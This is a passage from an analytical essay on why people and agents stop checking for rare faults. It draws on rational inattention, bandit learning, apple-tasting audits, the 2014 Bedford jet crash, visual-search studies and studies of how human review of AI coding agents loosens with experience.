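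They expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions where plenty of information is available in many forms. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at, but a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin is unlikely to pick out the most useful facts in time. Checks for rare faults resemble both cases, because the checking may be routine but the checker may have seen too few faults to have learned what they look like.

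Laboratory experiments have also found behaviour that an entropy cost does not predict. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place on a screen. Under an entropy cost, the likelihood of the place should have made no difference. In other experiments, people judge which of two colours of ball is more common. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but under an entropy cost the two tasks are equally difficult if the possible answers are equally likely. People who check for faults may therefore miss more than the theory predicts when a fault is in an unlikely place or when a faulty case looks much like a sound one.

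The most serious doubt concerns the effect of stakes. The entropy cost makes a strong assumption here, as Csaba (2021) points out in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*. For any two actions that the agent sometimes takes, the ratio between the posteriors at which it takes them equals e raised to the power of the payoff gap divided by λ. An extra dollar therefore changes the ratio by the same percentage whether the gap was $1 or $1 million. The 56-fold drop in the threshold comes from this exponential. But Caplin, Dean and Leahy, in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, list low responsiveness to incentives among the known ways people depart from the entropy model. If people who check for faults respond weakly too, doubling L will lower their threshold by much less than a factor of 56. Both papers propose more flexible cost functions that allow other responses. Until someone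 measures how a particular kind of checker reacts to stakes, it would be unwise to rely on a large L to keep that checker looking.

Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, object that models of rational inattention often depend on "difficult-to-test details" about how agents learn. They look for predictions that hold for any cost function under which better information costs more and agents can choose freely what to learn. They find that in most games these assumptions alone put almost no extra restriction on behaviour. Agents who choose what to learn can act just like agents who were simply given the same information, but they are worse off because they bear the cost of learning. An observer who sees only that a reviewer missed a fault will therefore have trouble telling whether the reviewer chose not to look or could not have seen it.

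Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory makes testable predictions, and that sufficiently detailed data on choices can in principle reveal the cost function. For a checker, this would mean recording decisions on cases known to be faulty or sound, at several base rates and levels of L. They also argue that many qualitative results, such as agents paying more attention when more is at stake, hold for any reasonable cost function. That is probably right, but a designer also needs quantitative results to judge whether an agent will keep checking for a fault that occurs in 0.1% of cases.

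### An agent that distrusts its prior

The calculations so far assume that the agent trusts its estimate of p. A wrong estimate does more damage when attention is a choice, because it affects what the agent looks at as well as how it interprets what it sees. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, studies an agent that allows for error by considering a range of priors around its estimate and picking the strategy that does best under the least favourable one. Melo shows that the condition for an option to drop out keeps the same form, with the worst-case prior in place of the agent's own.

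One of Melo's examples is a consumer choosing among five insurance plans, exactly one of which is a good fit. The plans' chances of being that one are 42%, 23%, 16%, 11% and 8%. A consumer who trusts these figures considers only the first two plans. As distrust grows, the consumer also considers the third, then the fourth, and finally all five. Melo proves that in this kind of problem, when distrust is measured by a measure related to entropy, more distrust never shrinks the set of options an agent considers. The result doesn't cover how much the agent learns about those options.

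One version of Melo's model limits how far the worst case can raise the probability of any state. If the limit is tenfold, the worst case in the fault example is that faults are ten times as common as the agent believes, so the agent keeps looking until its estimate falls below 0.041% instead of 0.41%. This partly addresses the worry about wrong priors, since an agent that underestimates the base rate by a factor of ten will still look wherever a calibrated agent would.

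But distrust also lowers the upper threshold from 18.5% to 1.85%, so when faults are common, the agent stops cases instead of checking them. An agent that estimates the base rate at 5% now acts as if it were 50% and stops every case without checking it. Stopping brings the same loss in both states, so it is always the safe choice, unlike any of the insurance plans.

Even for rare faults, this protection brings fairly large losses of its own. An agent that believes the base rate is 0.1% acts as if it were 1%, so it stops 60% of faulty cases and 2.7% of sound ones. If its belief was right, the needless stops alone lose 0.027 per case, more than the 0.020 it would have lost by never looking. If faults are really ten times as common, looking reduces the average loss only from 0.200 to 0.185. The gain would be larger for a higher L. A fixed degree of distrust also doesn't keep the agent looking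 indefinitely. If its estimate of the base rate keeps falling, it will eventually drop below 0.041%, and the agent will stop looking.

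## How a record of clean checks can end checking for good

An agent often learns how common faults are from its own checks, and each clean check lowers its estimate. A lucky run of clean checks can push the estimate below the break-even rate while the true rate is still above it. The agent then stops checking, and if only checks reveal faults, it will never find out that it was wrong.

### Stopping after 99 clean checks

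Suppose that a check costs 1, finds every fault and saves 100 each time it finds one, so that p* is 1%. The agent starts by treating every base rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n checks and f faults, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

(f + 1) / (n + 2).

After n checks with no faults, the estimated chance of a fault is 1/(n + 2). That is 50% before the first check, 8.3% after ten and 1% after 98. A short-sighted agent, one that considers only the present case, stops checking after 99 clean checks, when the estimate drops to 1/101.

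If the true base rate is 2%, the chance of 99 clean checks in a row is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. So at least 13.5% of agents stop checking even though checking still saves 2 for every 1 it costs. Others find a fault early and stop later. An agent with one fault on record stops if it reaches 199 checks without finding another, and an agent with two stops at 299. About 20% of agents eventually stop, and each then loses 1 per case on average.

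A more accurate first estimate can make an agent more likely to stop checking for good. Suppose an agent correctly estimates the fault rate at 2% and holds that estimate about as firmly as if it had seen one fault in 50 cases. It will stop if its first 51 checks are all clean, which has a 36% chance of happening. An agent with a uniform prior keeps checking for longer only because its starting estimate is far too high.

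An unreliable check also makes a wrong stop more likely if the agent assumes that a clean result means there is no fault. At a base rate of 2%, the chance of 99 clean results is 13.5% with a perfect check and 20% with one that finds 80% of faults.

### What the agent learns after it stops

If faults can be found only by checking, the agent never corrects its mistake. After another 10,000 cases, it has missed about 200 faults and still estimates the chance of a fault at 1/101. An agent that counts every unchecked case as sound does even worse, because its estimate falls to about 0.01%. If the loss from a fault rose tenfold, the first agent would start checking again but the second would not.

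Reports of missed faults limit the damage even when they arrive late. If customers report every fault, but only 1,000 cases later, about 20 faults escape before any report can arrive. If the agent leaves recent cases out of its estimate until reports on them are due, it will probably start checking again soon after the first report. If it counts every case without a report as sound, it takes about 2,000 cases to start checking again, because the 1,000 most recent cases always look clean, and by then about 40 faults have escaped.

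Incomplete reports of faults may not lead the agent to resume checking. If customers report only 40% of faults, the agent sees a rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%. The rate it sees is below break-even, so it keeps skipping checks however long it waits.

The trap disappears if the agent always finds out at once whether a case was faulty, even without a check. Skipping then provides as much evidence as checking, and the estimate approaches the true rate as cases accumulate. At a base rate of 2%, an agent that stopped after 99 clean checks has an 86% chance of seeing a fault within the next 99 cases, and one fault in that span is enough to make it resume checking. But it resumes only after a fault has escaped, so this feedback helps little where a single fault is catastrophic.

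### Why a patient agent checks for longer

A short-sighted agent ignores that a check today can improve its later decisions. Economists study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki describe an agent that must divide its turns between exploration, trying each arm to find out which is best, and exploitation, playing the arm that looks best so far. In the fault example, the two arms are checking and skipping. Compared with skipping, a check loses 1 if it comes out clean and gains 99 if it finds a fault. If only checks reveal faults, skipping provides no information.

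Simpler beliefs make the value of information easy to calculate. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the base rate is 2%, and otherwise thinks there are no faults. Each clean check multiplies the odds of a 2% rate by 0.98. A single fault proves that the rate is 2%, after which the agent keeps checking and gains an average of 1 per case.

Let q be the agent's current belief that the rate is 2%. A short-sighted agent checks as long as q × 0.02 × 100 is more than 1, so it stops when q falls below 50%. A patient agent also counts the future gain from learning that it should keep checking. If it gives each case 1% less weight than the one before, a gain of 1 on every later case is worth 99 today. It checks as long as q × 0.02 × (100 + 99) is more than 1, so it stops when q falls below 25%.

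| Weight of each case relative to the one before | Agent stops when q falls below | Clean checks before it stops | Chance of stopping if the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-sighted) | 50% | 109 | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 25% | 163 | 3.7% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 260 | 0.5% |

A more patient agent is much less likely to stop checking when it shouldn't, but any agent that gives the future less weight than the present runs some risk of this, even under the best plan. At some point, the expected benefit of resolving the remaining doubt no longer justifies the effort of another check.

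Economists call this incomplete learning. The classic result comes from Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010) that Rothschild showed even a seller who experiments optimally is not certain to learn the truth. Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) extended the analysis to a wide class of problems. They found that under general conditions an optimal agent's beliefs always converge, though not necessarily to the truth.

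Harrison and colleagues show how learning can stop in a pricing problem with two possible demand curves. In one of their examples, the curves cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy under either curve, so a sale at that price is no evidence for one curve over the other. A short-sighted seller's prices can converge on such a crossing point, even though the best price in this example is about 0.78 under one curve and 1.33 under the other. Two modified policies do much better by avoiding prices that give no information about which curve is right. Their expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

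An agent deciding whether to check gives up more under this remedy than the seller does. The seller can avoid a price of 1 and still charge the best price under either curve. For the agent, skipping the check is the best choice when faults are rare, but it reveals nothing. To keep learning, the agent therefore has to keep making some checks that it expects to leave it worse off.

### When the base rate rises later

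So far the base rate has been fixed, but if it can change, a long clean record can mislead even an agent that sees every fault. Suppose such an agent has recorded 5,000 sound cases when the base rate jumps to 2%. If it gives all its data equal weight, its estimate takes about 4,900 more cases to climb back to 1%, and about 98 faults escape in the meantime. If it uses only the last 500 cases, the estimate takes about 250 new cases to reach 1%, and five faults escape.

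Keskin and Zeevi (2015) reach a similar conclusion about sellers whose demand changes over time. They find that gradual changes can be more harmful than sudden ones because a seller may be practically unable to detect them. They recommend giving older observations less weight when demand drifts gradually.

An agent that discards old data can also start checking again when only checks reveal faults. Suppose the agent with the uniform prior uses only results from the last 1,000 cases. It checks 99 cases and skips about 900. As its oldest results then drop out, its estimate rises back to 1%, and it checks another 99. If the base rate is 0.1%, each round wastes about 90 checks. If the rate has risen to 2%, each round has an 86% chance of finding a fault, which would keep the agent checking for longer. An agent that remembers only its last 98 checks never stops, because its estimate cannot fall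 below 1%.

Whether it is worth exploring this much depends on how fast things change and how patient the agent is. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random. They find two very different kinds of optimal behaviour. In one, the monopolist experiments a great deal and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually becomes trapped in a limited range of actions. A small change in patience or the switching rate can move the monopolist from one to the other. A modest increase in how often the base rate changes could therefore cut the optimal amount of exploration from a lot to much less, because what the agent learns goes out of date sooner.

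### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) named this trap the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Agents that repeat what has worked avoid options that looked bad at first, so they rarely discover that a bad first impression was wrong. They do correct first impressions that were too good, because they keep trying those options. Denrell and March argue that faulty memory can protect people and organisations from the trap.

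Denrell and March show that this biases learning against novel options and risky ones. Checking for rare faults is risky because most checks find nothing and a few are very valuable. At a base rate of 2%, two thirds of agents find nothing in their first 20 checks. The bias is weaker in agents that learn slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. But these agents are also more likely to stay with an option that really is bad, just as an agent with a short memory keeps making checks that are no longer worthwhile.

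Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the effect occurs even if the agent only takes a smaller sample after a bad start, rather than stopping altogether. In one example, an option's payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end with a negative average. This happens because ten more trials dilute a good start more than one more trial dilutes a bad start.

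Suppose an agent checks for faults that have a base rate of 2%, and its first 100 checks are clean. Another 100 checks would, on average, raise the share of faults in its record to 1%, but if it cuts back to ten, the share would rise to only 0.18%.

Careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, are right on average across all the options they might face. But in the case he analyses, where payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a bell curve, most learners end up with an estimate below that average. A few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. If many teams decide separately whether to keep checking, most could therefore undervalue checks even though their average estimate is correct.

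### Overlooking evidence that is already there

In the hot stove effect, the agent lacks evidence because it avoids the option that would provide it. Schwartzstein (2014), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, describes a different failure, in which the evidence is freely available but the agent doesn't take it in. The agent notices a detail only if it already thinks the detail is likely enough to matter. It cannot later remember a detail it didn't notice, and it doesn't allow for the gap in its memory.

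Schwartzstein's 2009 version of the paper gives the example of a student trying to predict who will be friendly. Everyone is friendly at play and nobody is friendly at work, but the student meets professors mostly at work. The student always notices whether someone is a professor but never notices the setting. As a result, the student comes to expect friendliness from 29% of professors and 62% of other people, although occupation makes no difference.

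A software reviewer could make the same mistake. Suppose faults occur only in code that handles payments, and one programmer writes most of it. A reviewer who never records what the code does will conclude that this programmer is careless. The reviewer will then check the programmer's harmless changes too closely and other people's payment code too little. Seeing every fault at once won't correct this, because the reviewer still has no record of what the faulty code does.

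In Schwartzstein's basic model, the agent eventually either always notices the detail or never does. It is more likely to end up never noticing if it had little reason to suspect the detail at the start, or if other things occupy its attention. If the agent is busier at some times than at others, it notices the detail occasionally and eventually learns to pay more attention to it. It learns faster if its observations are hard to explain without the detail. A severe bias can still last a long time if a wrong explanation, such as a programmer's carelessness, fits the record well.

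Experience alone does not solve this problem. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein apply a similar theory to farming and show how very experienced people can keep falling short of what their technology allows.

### Why some checks must be forced

When an agent skips a check, it loses the evidence that the check would have given. Computer scientists study this as the apple tasting problem, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the toy example behind the name, in which a learner in a packing plant tries to recognise bad apples by sight but can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In the fault problem, tasting an apple corresponds to checking a case, and the apple's appearance to whatever the agent can tell about the case beforehand. The agent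 makes a mistake if it checks a sound case or skips a faulty one.

Suppose 10,000 cases come in 100 recognisable kinds, with 100 cases of each, and at most one kind is faulty. An agent that always finds out whether a case was faulty, even without checking it, can skip everything until the first fault appears and then check only that kind, so it makes at most one mistake. But an agent that learns only from checks can waste 100 checks by checking one case of each kind, or miss 100 faults by skipping everything.

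That 100 is the square root of the number of cases. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Apple Tasting* that this kind of growth comes from the one-sided feedback. They first assume that some rule in a known set predicts every fault correctly. A learner that always sees the truth then makes either a limited number of mistakes, however many cases there are, or a number proportional to the number of cases, T. If the learner sees the truth only when it checks, mistakes can also grow in proportion to √T, as they do when there is a single faulty kind among many sound ones. The reverse problem, where faults are common and only one kind is sound, is easy, because the agent can check everything until one check comes out clean and so make at most one mistake.

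The standard solution is to check some cases that the agent would rather skip. As *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains, one of the algorithms that Helmbold and colleagues devised picks apples at random from those it expects to reject and tastes them anyway. Raman and colleagues give the guarantee for their general method. If a learner that always sees the truth makes at most M₊ needless checks and misses at most M₋ faults, the method makes at most

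M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes on average when it learns only from checks.

The square root comes from balancing needless checks against missed faults. Suppose the agent checks a share r of the cases it would otherwise skip, which adds rT needless checks. Each time its current rule is wrong about a kind of case, the agent misses about 1/r faults before a forced check reveals the error. If this happens M₋ times, it misses about M₋/r faults in all. The total, rT + M₋/r, is smallest when r = √(M₋/T), and then equals 2√(T · M₋).

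With 10,000 cases and M₋ = 4, the best r is 2%, which leads to about 200 needless checks and 200 missed faults. With a million cases, the best r is 0.2%, and the two kinds of mistake together fall from 4% of cases to 0.4%. Forced exploration, such as random audits, can become rarer as the work goes on, but if it stops too soon, a mistaken rule may never be discovered. If a missed fault is 100 times as bad as a needless check, the best r rises tenfold, to 20% for the 10,000 cases.

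Learning can continue even if the forced checks aren't random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a method that uses no chance. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which cases to look at first, which makes some problems much easier. But the learner still makes roughly √T mistakes in the worst case when it has to find one faulty kind among many sound ones. In the example with 100 kinds, choosing the order doesn't help because the agent has no clue where to start.

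These guarantees require a rule that predicts faults perfectly. Raman and colleagues also cover the case where no rule does. The agent then makes more mistakes than the best available rule would, but the excess grows at most slightly faster than √T.

### How many clean checks justify stopping

The short-sighted agent stops checking when its average estimate of the base rate falls below break-even, which can happen while it is still quite uncertain. After 99 clean checks, an agent that began with a uniform prior should still assign a 37% chance to a base rate above 1%. A stricter agent would keep checking until its clean record would be very unlikely at any base rate above break-even.

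If the base rate is p*, the chance of k clean checks in a row is (1 − p*)ᵏ, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. Setting this chance to 5% gives the exact form of the 3/p* figure mentioned earlier:

k = ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p*)).

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three because ln 20 is close to 3. In Lijo's example, where the break-even rate is 0.85%, the requirement is 352 clean audits. At a break-even rate of 1%, it is 299, about three times as many as the short-sighted agent made. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of 299 clean checks in a row is 0.2%, compared with 13.5% for 99.

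The rule assumes that the audited cases are typical of those the agent will later skip, and that the audit finds every fault. If the audit finds only 80% of faults, Lijo's example needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. If one fault turns up, the agent needs about 4.7/p* audits in total for the same confidence.

The agent must not restart its count after every fault and stop checking at the first clean run that is long enough, because with unlimited attempts, any producer that isn't always faulty will eventually pass. If 2% of cases are faulty, a run of 299 clean checks first occurs after about 21,000 checks on average.

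The 95% confidence level is also a convention, and it doesn't depend on how many cases remain. An agent with 400 cases left would use most of them on the 299 audits required before it could stop. An agent with a million cases left might reasonably want far more certainty than 95%, because it would lose about a million by wrongly stopping at a base rate of 2%.

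## People who drop checks that still pay

The agents in the last section stopped checking after long clean records, or because they had cut themselves off from the evidence. People can stop much sooner. In one laboratory game, most players had stopped checking by the third round, even though checking was the better choice on average and they saw after every round what a check would have earned them.

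### A check that most people drop by the third trial

Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, modelled the choice between accepting a contract unread and first looking for hidden charges. Each of 48 participants, mostly students, played 100 trials on a computer. In each trial they pressed either "Check" or "Continue", and they had to work out from the results what each button did. The payoffs in points were:

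| | Hidden charge (10% of trials) | No hidden charge (90% of trials) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −11 | +2 | 0.7 |
| Check | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |

Each check used up 1 point and saved 11 points if there was a charge. Checking therefore broke even at a charge rate of 1/11, or 9.1%, and the true rate of 10% was just above that.

The share of participants who checked fell from 71% on the first trial to 54% on the second and 23% on the third, and it averaged 41% over all 100 trials. Saving effort cannot explain the drop, because a trial took three clicks whichever button people chose. Missing evidence cannot explain it either, because the screen showed the payoffs from both buttons after every trial, so people who skipped a check still learned whether it would have helped. Checking was better on average, but in nine trials out of ten people saw that it lost them a point or would have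 done so.

### The naive sampler

Roth and colleagues explain this behaviour with the naive sampler, a model that Ido Erev and the economist Alvin Roth had already fitted to other repeated choices. In the model, a person's first choice is random. Before each later choice, the person recalls a few past trials at random and picks the button that earned more in them. The number of trials recalled varies from one to nine, with each number equally likely.

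Suppose someone recalls five trials. The chance that none of them had a hidden charge is 0.9⁵, or 59%. "Continue" then looks better, because it earned 2 points a trial and "Check" earned 1. If one of the five had a charge, "Continue" earned −3 in total and "Check" earned +3, so checking looks better. This person therefore checks 41% of the time. Averaging over samples of one to nine trials gives 39%. The model's published prediction for the experiment is 34%, partly because people have very few trials to recall when they make their earliest choices.

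In Studies 2 and 3, Roth and colleagues reversed the odds so that checking usually gained points but was slightly worse on average, and people checked too much. If they simply disliked checking, they would have checked too little here as well. In Study 2, which imitates a driver reading incoming messages, skipping always earned 0, while checking earned 1 point in 90% of trials and lost 10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. In Study 3, looking for something better than an apparently good hotel deal usually gained a point but sometimes lost an outstanding offer, so checking averaged 1.9 points and skipping 2.0. Participants checked in 64% of trials in both studies, the rate the model predicted.

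A point was worth about half a US cent, so someone who never checked in Study 1 gave up only about five cents on average over the whole session. The buttons' average payoffs were also close enough to mislead someone with a perfect memory. A person who recalled every trial and chose the button with the better average so far would check in about 54% of trials in Study 1 and 46% in Study 2. Participants actually checked in 41% and 64%. These rates differ from the perfect-memory rates in the direction expected if people rely on small samples, but by much less than they differ from the ideal rates of 100% and 0%. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple, repeated problems with small payoffs. The quick repetition may matter less, since they cite an experiment in which people neglected rare events even when they made only one choice a day.

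If the naive sampler model is right, rarer faults are a much bigger problem. With a base rate of 1%, a sample of one to nine cases contains a fault only about 5% of the time, so the model predicts that people will check about 5% of cases. Raising the loss from an escaped fault hardly helps, because a larger loss doesn't change the decision when one remembered fault is already enough to favour checking, or when the sample contains no faults. An agent with an entropy cost, by contrast, responds very strongly to a larger loss. The naive sampler model assumes that every past case is equally easy to recall, which is doubtful for a disaster.

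Unlike the agent with a short memory in the last section, the naive sampler has no high starting estimate to keep it checking. It treats a clean sample as if there were no faults at all. (The participants did seem to begin with a belief that checking was wise, but it had little effect after three trials.)

### The Bedford flight record

Few workplaces record every skipped check, but an aircraft's flight recorder can. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, and a mechanical interlock that should have prevented a takeoff with the lock on did not work as intended. The pilots had also skipped the flight control check, which would have revealed the lock.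 In that check, a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in each direction.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), examined nine months of the jet's data, covering 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots. They had omitted the complete check before 98% of the 175 takeoffs that preceded the accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* lists the checks they did make by takeoff number, which gives this sequence:

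| Takeoffs | Complete checks | Partial checks | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | 2 | 9 | 33 |
| 45–88 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| 89–132 | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| 133–176 | 0 | 2 | 42 |

The complete checks came before takeoffs 3 and 14. Twelve of the 16 partial checks left out only the rudder. The gust lock holds all three kinds of control surface, so even a partial check would have revealed that it was engaged, but the last partial check came 12 flights before the accident. Both pilots took refresher courses in September 2013, soon after the recording begins, which may be why so many of the checks are near the start.

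These pilots had nearly the same feedback as the participants in Study 1. On each of the 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators began to move normally at about 60 to 80 knots, so after every skipped check the crew could tell that the controls had been free. The pilots also shared the risk of skipping the check, since they were on the aircraft.

Their clean record was still far too short to justify skipping the check. If a check uses $10 of time and a crash costs $100 million, the check breaks even when the controls are locked on one takeoff in ten million. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million clean takeoffs to be confident that locked controls are rarer than that. No crew can fly that many, so crews can't learn from their own flights whether this check is worth making.

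The NTSB concluded that the omissions were "intentional, habitual noncompliance", but acknowledged it had little hard evidence about the reasons. It thought procedural drift probably played a part, in which a crew that never finds a problem with a check comes to see it as unimportant and starts skipping it, until skipping becomes normal. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier remembered a complete control check before each flight. That fits a gradual drift, but the captain might also have been more careful in front of a stranger.

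There was little to stop such a drift. The two pilots flew almost entirely with each other, while pilots at a large airline keep flying with new colleagues and have to work in a standard way. One of the two was the company's chief pilot, responsible for making sure crews followed procedures. The company passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not observe any flights.

### How common are skipped control checks?

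At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association analysed 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft from 2013 to 2015 for its report *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*. Crews made only a partial flight-control check before 15.62% of flights and no check before 2.03%, so nearly 18% of flights took off without the full check.

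The Bedford accident had little lasting effect on these figures, apparently because one widely reported disaster did not outweigh thousands of uneventful takeoffs. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it, but partial checks remained about as common. In the last three months of 2015, just after the NTSB published its final report, 17.58% of flights still lacked a full check, almost exactly the average for the preceding period.

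The true rate across business aviation may be higher. Only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that volunteer for one are probably more careful than the rest.

The NBAA blames complacency and a lack of discipline, but its data cannot establish either. A recorder registers how far the control surfaces moved, but not whether the pilot decided the check was pointless, forgot it, or thought a partial check was enough. The last is possible because, as the NBAA's own team noticed, manufacturers describe the check in different ways. The data are also anonymous. Mark points out in *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance* that operators would be reluctant to share data otherwise, but that anonymity makes the causes hard to study. The published totals don't show whether a few crews almost never make the full check or most crews occasionally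 skip it, and these would need different remedies.

### Rare targets in visual search

People who carry out a check can still miss what it was meant to find, and they do so more often when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

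Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session. Since the cancers were the same, harder images cannot explain the difference.

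The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers usually describe the effect with signal detection theory, which separates a searcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from other things) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before they report a target). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. This may be an overestimate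 because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

A stricter criterion can be the right choice. When half the images contain a target, a searcher might miss 7% of targets and report a target in 7% of the images without one. In the standard model, which assumes the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, this searcher would make the fewest errors at 1% prevalence by missing 53% of targets. That is sensible only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion is the same as at 50% prevalence, and the searcher should still miss only 7%.

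### Failure to look and failure to see

A searcher can miss a target by never looking at it, or by looking at it without recognising it. *Errors in visual search* (2025) calls the first a search error and the second a recognition error, and researchers can tell them apart with eye tracking. Both become more common when targets are rare. In an account that Wolfe helped develop, searchers have one threshold for giving up and another for accepting an item as a target. Low prevalence makes them give up sooner and require more evidence before they accept an item.

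Failing to look resembles the shortened check in the search model. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists miss as many as 30% of cancers, and in more than a third of those misses they never look directly at the area around the cancer. The same paper attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that explanation for displays with moving items.

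People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking of something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

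That would be a large change in how psychologists understand the effect, and it needs more evidence. Dewis and colleagues asked people about their mind wandering but did not vary it. The response times are also hard to explain by a single cause. When no target was present, people answered faster if targets were rare, but more slowly if their minds were wandering. Some people may have been giving up early while others' minds wandered. Giving up early can be a choice, and perhaps a reasonable one, but a person whose mind has wandered has not decided that the check is no longer worthwhile.

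Immediate feedback lets an ideal learner recover from a wrong decision to stop checking, but in people it seems to make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to report finding nothing. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some classification tasks, and people start to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category.

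People also adjust to each kind of target separately. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect by mixing in extra trials with known targets and feedback. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Practice at finding one kind of fault may therefore do little to help people find another.

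### How review of AI output changes with experience

If people check less as clean cases accumulate, people who review AI agents' work should show it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and average comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

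In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences, fits the data better than justified trust. They reason that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

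The search model gives a reason to doubt this, because a calibrated reviewer also spends less time on a producer that has improved. Both explanations therefore predict less inspection. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of inspection, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The agents may well have improved, because all four of the main ones received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they accept that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code got better. Settling the question would require measuring how many of the approved changes were faulty.

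Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, its coding agent, are similarly hard to interpret. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They may have stopped checking every action beforehand and instead watched the whole task more loosely. Anthropic adds, in a text The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise in sessions without approval may come from users who always wanted more independence and gradually learned to change the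 settings.

Later figures will be even harder to interpret as a sign of trust. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier screens the agent's actions. On those plans, a user who no longer approves each action may just have kept the default.

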